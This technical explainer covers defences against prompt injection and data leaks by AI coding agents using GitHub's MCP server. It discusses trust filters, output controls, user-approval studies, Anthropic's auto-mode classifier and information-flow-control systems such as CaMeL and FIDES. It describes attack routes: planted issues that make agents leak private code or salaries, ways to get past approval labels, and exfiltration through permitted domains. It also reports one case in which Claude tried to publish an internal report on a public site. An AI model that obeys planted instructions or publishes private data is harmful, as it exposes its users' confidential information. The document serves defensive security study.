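One of those checks lets users see text they wrote, even if they have no push access. Suppose a contractor without push access to `garden-planner` is the first to use a company's shared server. The server stores the contractor as the current user, so when an employee's agent later reads an issue by the contractor, the server can treat the issue as the employee's own writing and pass it to the agent. According to GitHub's advisory, which Docker Scout reproduces, the server could also get wrong whether a repository was private or an author had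 push access, because it looked these up with the first user's token. If that token expired, all later lookups failed until someone restarted the server.

The fix gave each request its own connection. *Lockdown mode* (kerobbi, 2026) describes the problem more narrowly than the advisory does, as only mistaking one user for another. It adds that the flaw did not affect confidentiality, because the repository details stored on the server did not leak between users. An attacker would probably have needed access to the shared server to exploit the flaw deliberately, and the advisory rates its severity as medium. Even so, a planted issue that gets past Lockdown mode can lead an agent to leak data using its own user's token.

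### Five levels of trust

Lockdown mode divides authors into two groups. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product involved in GitLost, has a more detailed system called integrity filtering, which labels every item based on its author and whether a maintainer has approved it. According to GitHub, there are five levels.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits in the default branch, whoever wrote them |
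| `approved` | Items by owners, members and collaborators, recognised bots, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Items by past and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Items by people with no history in the project |
| `blocked` | Items by users whom the maintainers have blocked |

The workflow's author sets a minimum level, which can be anything except `blocked`. A gateway between the agent and GitHub removes everything below that level before the model receives the result, and logs what it removed. The minimum defaults to `approved` in public repositories. GitHub's example log shows the gateway removing an item from the results of `list_issues`, the tool that is missing from the Lockdown documentation.

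With the default setting, the agent never receives a stranger's issue in `garden-planner`, because the issue has level `none`. The setting would also remove an issue like Invariant's.

Maintainers can change the level of a single issue. They can choose a GitHub label, such as `human-reviewed`, that raises any item with that label to `approved`. They can also list trusted users, such as a contractor who is not a member of the organisation. A refusal label lowers an item to `none`, even if it also has an approval label or a trusted author. Blocking a user overrides everything else.

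Maintainers can also do this with emoji reactions if they turn that feature on. By default, a thumbs-up or heart from someone at `approved` level raises an item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to `none`. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a negative reaction wins if an item has both. This lets a maintainer mark which comments in a long discussion an agent should read.

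An item's text can change after the item is approved. A stranger could post an ordinary bug report, wait for the approval label and then edit in instructions for the agent. Neither GitHub's reference page nor GitHub Next's article mentions a rule that withdraws approval after an edit. Maintainers who depend on these labels would be wise to check the edit history before starting the agent.

The filter has a smaller gap in how it handles commands that a workflow can run before the agent starts. When these preparatory commands fetch data from GitHub, a separate filter applies the minimum level but ignores the list of blocked users. If an attacker has taken over a collaborator's account, blocking that account stops the agent's own tool calls from returning its comments, but a preparatory command could still fetch them and save them in a file that the agent reads.

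GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker with a maintainer's account can write text that the filter trusts. It also says that the system does not yet stop private data from moving between repositories, so a planted instruction that passes the filter could cause a leak.

### An agent that has to read strangers' issues

Author-based filters work well for an agent that fixes bugs after a maintainer has looked at them. A triage agent, however, sorts new issues, adds labels, spots duplicates and asks for missing details, and most issues in a popular public project come from outsiders.

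Suppose `garden-planner` receives 20 issues in a month: two from maintainers, six from past contributors and 12 from people with no history in the project. The triage agent receives two of them with the default minimum of `approved` and eight with `unapproved`. To triage all 20, it needs `none`, which also lets through any attack. The filter is even less suitable for a spam detector, because it removes most of the spam the detector is supposed to find.

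GitHub says users can turn off Lockdown mode for tasks such as triage, planning and spam detection if the workflow has other safety controls. For integrity filtering, GitHub Next suggests the `unapproved` level for triage, and GitHub uses the same level in an example of a maintenance agent. Another page of GitHub's documentation assigns triage bots to `none` because they have to process untrusted input.

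The middle setting is a weak compromise. It keeps the agent from seeing bug reports by new users, who may be the first to notice a problem with installation. A patient attacker can also get past it by first contributing something harmless, such as a spelling fix. Once a maintainer merges the fix, the attacker counts as a contributor, and the agent can read later issues from the same account.

Approval labels do not solve the problem for triage, because a maintainer has to read each new issue before the agent can, and by then has done much of the sorting. The labels are more useful for dividing the work between two agents. The first reads every issue but has no access to private code and can only sort issues. The second can read private code but receives only issues that a maintainer has approved.

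This arrangement fails if the first agent can apply the approval label. GitHub's reference page says that the label raises the trust level of any item that carries it, and does not mention a check on who added it. GitHub Next's example accepts two approval labels, `agent-approved` and `triaged`. A project might well let its triage agent add the second. An attacker could then write an issue that persuades the first agent to mark it as triaged, which would pass the issue to the agent with access to private code. The maintainers need to reserve the approval label for people.

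For the first agent, limiting private data is more practical than limiting strangers' text. Its token can cover only `garden-planner`, or the workflow can restrict its GitHub tools to public repositories. An attacker may still get it to mislabel issues or post nonsense, but it has no private code to leak. Some triage needs private code, for example to tell whether a crash in the public library comes from a bug already fixed in `client-billing`. An agent doing this has to read both the stranger's report and the private fix, so preventing a leak depends on controlling what it can publish.

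## Limiting what can leave, and asking the user

An agent can safely read both a stranger's bug report and a private fix as long as nothing private reaches a page the stranger can see. GitHub and other companies have built checks on what an agent sends out. Many hosts also ask the user for approval before the agent acts, although some now let another model decide.

### What push protection recognises

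In August 2025 GitHub extended push protection, its existing check for credentials in uploaded code, to its hosted MCP server. GitHub scans the inputs of every tool call that involves a public repository and blocks the call if it finds a secret such as an access token. Users can follow a link to override the block, unless they have opted out of push protection for their own account. According to GitHub, the check is on by default and now also covers private repositories with Advanced Security, a paid product.

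Secret scanners rely on many companies issuing keys in a fixed format, for example with the same few letters at the start. An injected agent might try to put private material into a pull request on `garden-planner`.

| Text in the pull request | Would the scan catch it? |
|---|---|
| An API key from a settings file in `client-billing` | Yes, if the key has a known format |
| The developer's salary | No |
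| The developer's plan to move abroad | No |
| The code that calculates each client's discount | No, unless it contains a key |

A salary is hard to recognise because it looks like any other number. Private code is even harder to recognise because a pull request normally contains code. GitHub said at launch that the feature would not stop leaks of data other than secrets.

If the discount code contains a key, the scan blocks the whole call. GitHub then advises removing the secret and trying again, and an agent that does this can publish the rest of the code.

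### Safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost demonstration, has stricter controls on publishing. The agent has no permission to write to GitHub. It submits requests, such as posting a comment, to the safe outputs component, which stores them until the agent finishes. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a second model then examines the stored requests. If it approves them, separate jobs with limited write permissions carry them out.

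GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lets a workflow's author choose which kinds of write to allow. By default, each run can create at most one issue, one comment and one pull request, if the author has allowed them. Filters also remove credentials and links to unapproved sites. These limits keep an injected agent from flooding a project with spam, or from changing code when the author has allowed only comments.

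However, a single permitted write is enough to leak private data. The body of a new issue can hold 65,000 characters, enough for three source files of 20,000 characters each. The filters check the text for credentials and unwanted links but don't check who can read it, so GitLost's comment could expose a private README on a public page.

When an author lists no outputs, GitHub still allows the agent to open one issue per run unless the author turns this off. Authors may not expect this, since they listed nothing for the agent to publish. In a public repository, anyone can read that issue, so it can leak private data.

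The second model normally uses the same AI engine as the workflow, with instructions to look for threats. It receives the stored requests, any code changes and the original prompt, but has no access to the live repositories, so it can't check whether a paragraph also appears in a private file. Workflow authors can add instructions for it or connect other scanners.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lists the remaining risk that an agent may produce text that looks legitimate and stays within the limits but is inappropriate in context. It recommends monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review. These could uncover a leak in a comment, but the attacker may already have read it by then. A preview mode shows the proposed writes without making them, which helps only if somebody reads the preview.

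### Firewalls and permitted destinations

The firewall in GitHub Agentic Workflows allows connections only to listed domains, so an injected agent can't send private code to an attacker's own website. It did not stop GitLost, because the agent posted the private text in a comment, which it was permitted to do.

Attackers can also receive stolen data through a permitted domain. Willison discusses several cases in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The agent uploaded the user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, whose domain was on the list of permitted domains. In 2025 Levi and Noma found that Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. They registered it and received customer data from Salesforce's agent. Such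 a list therefore has to reflect who can receive data at each domain, and someone has to keep it up to date.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which is unrelated to GitHub's setting of the same name, restricts outgoing requests from ChatGPT. It doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model or distorting an answer. Willison welcomed it because fixed rules enforce the restriction, so an attacker can't get around it by manipulating the model. OpenAI's head of security described it as a tool for people at elevated risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

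### The NSA's advice

The US National Security Agency recommends similar restrictions for organisations that use MCP. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) advises sending outgoing connections through a filtering proxy or data loss prevention software, which searches outgoing data for sensitive material. It also recommends separating tools for public data from tools for sensitive data, checking each tool's output before passing it on, and logging every call with its exact parameters.

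Separating the tools for public and private repositories would address the GitHub leak most directly. GitHub's server uses the same tools for both, so an organisation would need two connections with different tokens and would have to avoid using both in the same conversation.

Filtering is harder for a proxy, because calls to GitHub's hosted server go to the same service whichever repository they concern. The July 2026 protocol revision could help, because it lets a server's developer mark certain inputs to be copied into the web request's header, where a proxy can read them without interpreting the whole message (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). If GitHub marked the owner and repository this way, a proxy able to read the headers could block writes to public repositories.

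The NSA says that in the GitHub case, "malicious or compromised tools" read private content and published it. In Invariant's demonstration, the malicious text was in a GitHub issue, and the tools were neither malicious nor compromised. An organisation that took the NSA's description literally might inspect the server's code, find nothing wrong and remain exposed.

The guidance also criticises poor approval workflows. Some MCP products have no way to record a user's approvals, and an approved server can often gain new capabilities without another approval prompt. Yet none of the nine headings under the NSA's recommendations concerns approval.

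### What MCP asks of hosts

According to Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" here has no formal force because it is in lower case, and the specification gives such words formal force only in capitals. The specification also acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce consent.

The July 2026 page on tools recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, and that hosts show the user a tool's inputs before sending them so that the user can notice data leaving. The capitalised "SHOULD" marks this as a strong recommendation, but a host with a good reason not to ask the user can still comply.

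Hosts can use tool annotations to decide when to ask the user. These are hints from the server about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data, makes destructive changes, or interacts with the outside world. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that hosts must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers questioned how a host could use information it couldn't trust.

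GitHub's server can be trusted to provide accurate hints, but they would have done little to stop the May 2025 leak. A host that automatically approves read-only tools would have let the agent list the issues and read the private READMEs without asking the user. The host would first have asked for approval when the agent tried to write to `pacman`, which the user expected it to do.

The hint about destructive changes is no better suited to leaks. Model Context Protocol advises developers to mark tools that only add things as non-destructive. Opening a pull request deletes nothing, so a host that warns only about destructive actions would not warn about it, even though nobody can undo the leak once an attacker has read the pull request. The hint is also the same for every call to a tool, so it can't reflect that a pull request may be visible to everyone in one repository and to only three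 colleagues in another.

A host could combine tool annotations with a record of the session, for example to ask the user for approval when an agent that has read private data tries to contact an external system. As of March 2026, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts. About 17% of users had turned on GitHub's read-only mode, which the Model Context Protocol project calls the closest equivalent in production.

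### Would the user stop the leak?

The case for human approval is that a person who sees private data about to become public will refuse. This depends on four assumptions:

1. The host asks before the data becomes public.
2. The prompt shows everything the call will send.
3. The user realises that the content is private and the destination is public.
4. The user is still reading the prompts.

Hosts often don't ask the user for approval. GitLost's workflow ran with no user present, and GitHub's specification for safe outputs rejects manual approval as a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation. Users also turn prompts off, for example by choosing "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of Claude Code, its coding agent, have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told it to stop asking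 about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

Even a careful user might check the wrong approval prompt. In the May 2025 session, the agent committed the changed README before it opened the pull request. The changed file is in the commit call, while the pull request call contains the branch names, a title and a description. Anyone can read a commit on any branch of a public repository, so a user who waited for the pull request to check the text would have been too late.

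The prompt may also leave out the important part. Cursor's dialog in 2025 didn't show the stolen SSH key, and in the WhatsApp attack the stolen messages were off the side of the screen. Hosts can fix such displays, but the user may still not understand the full text. Most people would notice their own salary in a game's README, but they could easily miss twelve lines from `client-billing` in a 200-line code change. This is especially likely in an organisation with hundreds of repositories, where users may not be able to tell from a repository's name whether it is public.

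The best evidence on how much attention users pay to permission prompts also comes from Anthropic. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but perhaps because they want a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger.

In a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

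The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison between early and late prompts is between different testers. Unless the vendor assigned the timing at random, some of the decline could have occurred because faster, less attentive testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

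The study did not test leaks through GitHub. If its result carried over and the user had two independent chances to stop a leak, at the private read and at the commit, the leak would still get through about 75% of the time (0.864²). Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent with all three dangerous properties to act under human supervision, so it needs a much better form of approval than a long series of prompts.

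### Approval by a classifier

In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier, a model trained to sort safe actions from risky ones, takes over the user's job of reviewing tool calls. Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview, then on 14 August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, except for users who had pinned another setting. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans.

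The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

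Before a push or pull request, Anthropic's classifier also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, which would help against GitHub leaks. It can also stop leaks that involve no attacker. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Anthropic's published counts give the following breakdown.

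| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both auto mode and the testers to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, including attempts to steal data. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of the attacks the old version had caught. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

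Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, followed 5.83% of the attacks under automatic review and 19.03% under full access.

This result is weak evidence about auto mode itself. With permission checks bypassed, Anthropic's models followed only 0.09% of the attacks (about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models), so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Repeated attempts at one scenario are also not independent. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one test, a 95% confidence interval for the share that could succeed reaches 5.0%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and a stronger attacker might do much better, as in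 Gray Swan's tests.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but it is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

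Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the preview, warned that auto mode would also occasionally block harmless actions. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but this figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He objected that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubted that any version could recognise every malicious third-party package whose installation looks routine. In 2025 he had called 99% "a failing grade" in application security. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

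Both positions can be right because they compare the classifier with different alternatives. A classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands is a large improvement for a developer who would otherwise approve every prompt. But a company deciding whether to give an agent that reads strangers' issues access to all its private code could withhold the code instead, and an 11% miss rate is a reason to do that.

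Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Someone who reviews two such changes a day may be more attentive than someone answering their fiftieth prompt, but the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

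## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

A secret scanner misses the discount code from `client-billing` because nothing in the code itself shows that it is private. The host could have determined this from the file's source, a private repository. Information flow control preserves this information by having software outside the model label each piece of data, pass the labels on to whatever the agent derives from it, and check them before the agent acts. The method is designed on the assumption that an attacker may fool the model, so it does not have to detect attacks.

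### The read and write rules

The integrity filtering in GitHub Agentic Workflows is based on a version of this method that GitHub Next calls decentralised information flow control. Every agent and data item has a secrecy label and an integrity label, each a set of tags. A secrecy tag names a private repository the data came from, such as `repo:rivera/client-billing`, so public data has an empty secrecy label. Integrity tags record how much the maintainers trust the data.

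Let Sₐ and Iₐ be the agent's secrecy and integrity labels, and Sᵣ and Iᵣ those of the resource it wants to use. The rules are

read allowed if Sᵣ ⊆ Sₐ and Iᵣ ⊇ Iₐ

write allowed if Sᵣ ⊇ Sₐ and Iᵣ ⊆ Iₐ

The agent may read only data that its secrecy label covers and that meets its minimum level of trust. It may write only to places at least as restricted as the data it might have read, and only where its integrity is high enough.

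Let p be the tag of the private repository that contained the salary in the May 2025 attack. An agent that can read this repository has the secrecy label {p}. The public repository `pacman` has the empty label, ∅.

| Call | Secrecy comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in `pacman` | ∅ ⊆ {p} is true | Allowed |
| Read the private README | {p} ⊆ {p} is true | Allowed |
| Commit to `pacman` or open a pull request there | ∅ ⊇ {p} is false | Blocked |

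If its label had been ∅ instead, the agent could have opened the pull request but not read the private README. The salary stays private either way. Paraphrasing the README would not help the attacker, because the rule compares only labels.

A system can fix the agent's label in advance or extend it as the agent reads. If the system extends the label, the agent can work normally on `pacman` until it opens a private file, after which it can no longer write to `pacman`. This is more flexible than Invariant's limit of one repository per session, which would stop the agent from opening the private file.

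A small program called a reference monitor makes the comparisons. It treats tags as meaningless strings, and a separate component, called a guard, assigns them. The guard for GitHub, for example, tags a collaborator's comment as approved. A developer would add Jira by writing a new guard, without changing the monitor.

### The half that GitHub left out

Integrity checks can stop this attack only by hiding the planted issue. A maintainer who wants an agent to triage strangers' issues has to lower the agent's minimum integrity to `none`, which makes Iₐ empty. The planted issue then passes the read rule. The private README passes too, because everything in a private repository counts as approved. Opening a pull request also passes, because that write requires no particular level of trust. Only the secrecy comparison would block the leak.

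In mid-2026 GitHub Next wrote that its system tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop that data from reaching unauthorised destinations. GitHub Next planned to add enforcement and extend it to other services, so that an agent could not copy a private Slack channel into a public issue.

In May, GitHub's reference page for the filter listed no setting for secrecy. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance available in July, presents safe outputs and integrity filtering as the two safety mechanisms. In GitLost, which became public the same month, an agent read the private repository `testlocal` and then commented on the public repository `poc`. The secrecy rule for writes forbids this, and GitHub may have begun enforcing the rule since then.

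### A planner that does not read the data

Labeling a whole conversation is crude, because once an agent has read a stranger's issue, the system has to treat everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by the stranger. An alternative is to keep the issue away from the model that chooses the actions.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can instruct the software to display that variable but never receives its contents.

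Separating a privileged model from a quarantined one protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an attacker's text in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, although it never read the attacker's instructions.

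DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and records where each value came from. For example, if the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, CaMeL records that the address came from that email.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder.
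2. A custom interpreter runs the program and marks the fetched email as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter marks it as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

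CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, can also record who may read a value, so a policy can stop a private document from going to an outsider even when the outsider's address is genuine.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence that did not simply add more AI. He also quoted its designers' admission that it does not fully solve prompt injection, because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions. CaMeL would also have trouble with the request in Invariant's demonstration, because the work depends on the content of the issues, and "address the issues" does not give the planning model enough information to write a program.

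### FIDES: a planner that may look, at a price

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model read outside text when necessary but then restricts what the model can do. It gives each value an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label that can list who may read it. A value derived from several others is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Rivera and Chen can read one document, and Rivera and Osei another, only Rivera may read a summary of both.

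A task then proceeds like this:

1. A tool returns a result, and FIDES checks the label of each field. It shows the planner trusted fields, such as an issue number, but stores a stranger's text in a variable and shows only the variable's name.
2. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
3. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about the variable. The planner can restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no.
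4. If it needs the full text, it can inspect the variable. The text enters the planner's context, which becomes untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with the tool's policy and refuses the call if they do not satisfy it.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the trusted-action policy, the agent must have decided to make the tool call in a trusted context. Under the permitted-flow policy, everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it. A tool that sends data out can require both or accept either.

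Accepting either one allows robust declassification, which means releasing private data to people who could not otherwise read it, but only if untrusted data cannot have influenced the decision. The owner of a private roadmap can therefore ask the agent to publish it, but an issue filed by a stranger cannot cause the agent to do so.

| Context in which the agent decides | Public data | Private data |
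|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Allowed | Allowed, as robust declassification |
| Untrusted | Allowed | Blocked |

Only the blocked case meets all three conditions for a leak. Toxic flow analysis looks for the same combination among an agent's tools, whereas FIDES checks the data the agent has read.

In Invariant's demonstration, the planner would have had to inspect the planted issue to address it, which would have made its context untrusted. Once it read the private README, the public would no longer have been among the permitted readers, so FIDES would have refused the pull request. If the agent had read nothing private, it could still have proposed a fix for the game. A policy that allowed only trusted actions would have blocked that harmless fix too.

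### Security and lost work on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. Costa and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, using an attack designed for an attacker who knows the agent's tools. The completion rates below were measured without attacks and are unweighted averages over the four settings.

| System | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
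|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES with policy checks off | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks on | 0 | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues arrived at the zeros by manually reviewing the benchmark's own scoring, which had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. They discounted successes when, for example, FIDES had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack altered text without changing the agent's actions. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policy, but a user could still receive a misleading summary.

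FIDES's task completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's. About 24 of those points were lost even with the policy checks off, so much of the drop came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with variables. The stronger reasoning model o1 recovered some of this loss, raising FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a stricter design that writes the whole plan and checks its data flows before running any tool. No AgentDojo attack succeeded, but turning on the flow checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks use outside data in a sensitive action. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent needs the account number that the sender wrote on it.

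### Asking the user less often

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss for such defences, including CaMeL and FIDES, at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because an ordinary agent in real use has to ask for approval before consequential actions. Benchmarks score it as if approvals were free and unlimited, while a defended agent gets none. They propose measuring

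TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals each) / (all tasks)

With o3-mini and no approvals, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES completed 50.1%, and the researchers' own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%.

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner which policies apply, making it justify opening a variable, and letting it ask the user to endorse untrusted text, which means treating that text as trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

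Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. None worked against Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user's only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither required the planner to read the planted text.

Endorsement also makes more depend on a single decision. If the owner of `pacman` had endorsed the planted issue, its text would have counted as trusted, and robust declassification would have allowed the salary to be released. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop calls caused by an injection, which is optimistic given that the testers in Anthropic's permission study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Prudentia does at least prompt the user separately for each release of private data, because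 whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

### SAMOS: labels on MCP tools

CaMeL and FIDES both change how the agent plans. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway that sits between the host and its MCP servers and leaves the planner unchanged. Each tool's developer or an administrator labels what the tool reads and where it writes as high or low secrecy.

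In Ntousakis's walkthrough of the May 2025 attack, listing a public repository's issues marks the session as low secrecy, so the gateway refuses to let the agent read the private repository. GitHub Next's rules would allow that read but block the later public write. Blocking the read keeps the private README out of the model's context, but it also stops a developer from consulting `client-billing` after looking at a public issue, even if the agent would publish nothing.

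A fixed label does not suit `get_file_contents`, which reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests having the tool report the secrecy of each result, or splitting it into one tool for public repositories and another for private ones. SAMOS also ties its record to a session that starts when a client connects to a server, but the July 2026 revision removed those sessions.

The thesis contains this one case study and no benchmark, so it shows how the gateway would handle the known attack but not how much ordinary work it would block.

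### Flowsh: labels on files and commands

Coding agents also run shell commands, and the text of a command does not reliably show what it will do. A script can start other programs, open files and contact websites. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) tracks these effects as the command runs.

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which network addresses it contacts. It combines the labels of those files and addresses with the label of the agent's context. It holds back changes to files until the command finishes, then either applies them, if the policy allows, or asks the user. It checks network requests before sending them, because data can't be taken back once a server has received it.

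Flowsh also stores labels with files. If one agent saves a stranger's instructions in a notes file, the file is still labeled untrusted when another agent reads it in a later conversation.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and coding tasks and 19 attacks, running each three times. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controlled the model's output once planted text reached it, so the results do not depend on the model's resistance to injection.

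| Measure | No restrictions | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with an approver | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Tasks completed without an approver | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Successful attacks without an approver | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

The approver in this test denied every call influenced by the attacker and approved all others. A real user would make mistakes but would also see far fewer prompts. In 39 of the 45 attack runs with an approver, the first prompt concerned the attack. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether people make better decisions with the information Flowsh can show them.

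With tracking, each shell command took between 412 and 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 without restrictions, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

Flowsh gives one label to everything at a network address, so `client-billing` and `garden-planner` get the same label when the agent uses Git from the command line. This is an important gap on GitHub, because a setting that lets private code go there would allow a push to either repository. In these tests, a separate module labelled the results of MCP calls. Every data-theft attack tried to send the data to the attacker's own server, so the tests do not show how Flowsh would handle a leak through a public pull request.

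### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the data that the agent's tools can use, d₁ and d₂, which differ only in their private parts. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent makes. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂)

where =ᴸ means that all the public data is the same. A sequence of calls that copies the salary into a public pull request breaks this rule, because changing the salary would change the pull request.

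The property assumes a fixed sequence of calls. It does not cover what an outsider can learn from which sequence the agent chooses, or from the timing and size of network traffic. FIDES also assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not protect against tool poisoning.

Robust declassification leaves another gap because it allows private data to be released when no untrusted text influenced the release. An agent that publishes internal screenshots by mistake while following its user's request would pass the check. Kim and colleagues point out that removing this exception would also catch the model's own mistakes, but it would require more approvals and the agent would complete fewer tasks without a user.

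### When the labels are wrong

None of these checks can correct a wrong label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts the labels and the software that passes them on among the parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure.

The AgentDojo test of FIDES made labelling unusually easy. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test enforcement, but a company cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. The agent judged a payment suspicious because of its large amount, which was labelled trusted, and changed the password. In a real bank, whoever sends a payment chooses the amount, so an outsider could have triggered that change.

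GitHub's labels have a similar weakness, because they miss outsiders' text that a support system or a colleague has copied into a trusted place.

### When everything becomes restricted

A model mixes all the text in its context, so it is safest to assume that every input influenced every output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the result as label explosion, in which labels accumulate until they no longer distinguish anything. An agent that reads private notes may later be unable to answer a public bug report, even if the answer has nothing to do with the notes.

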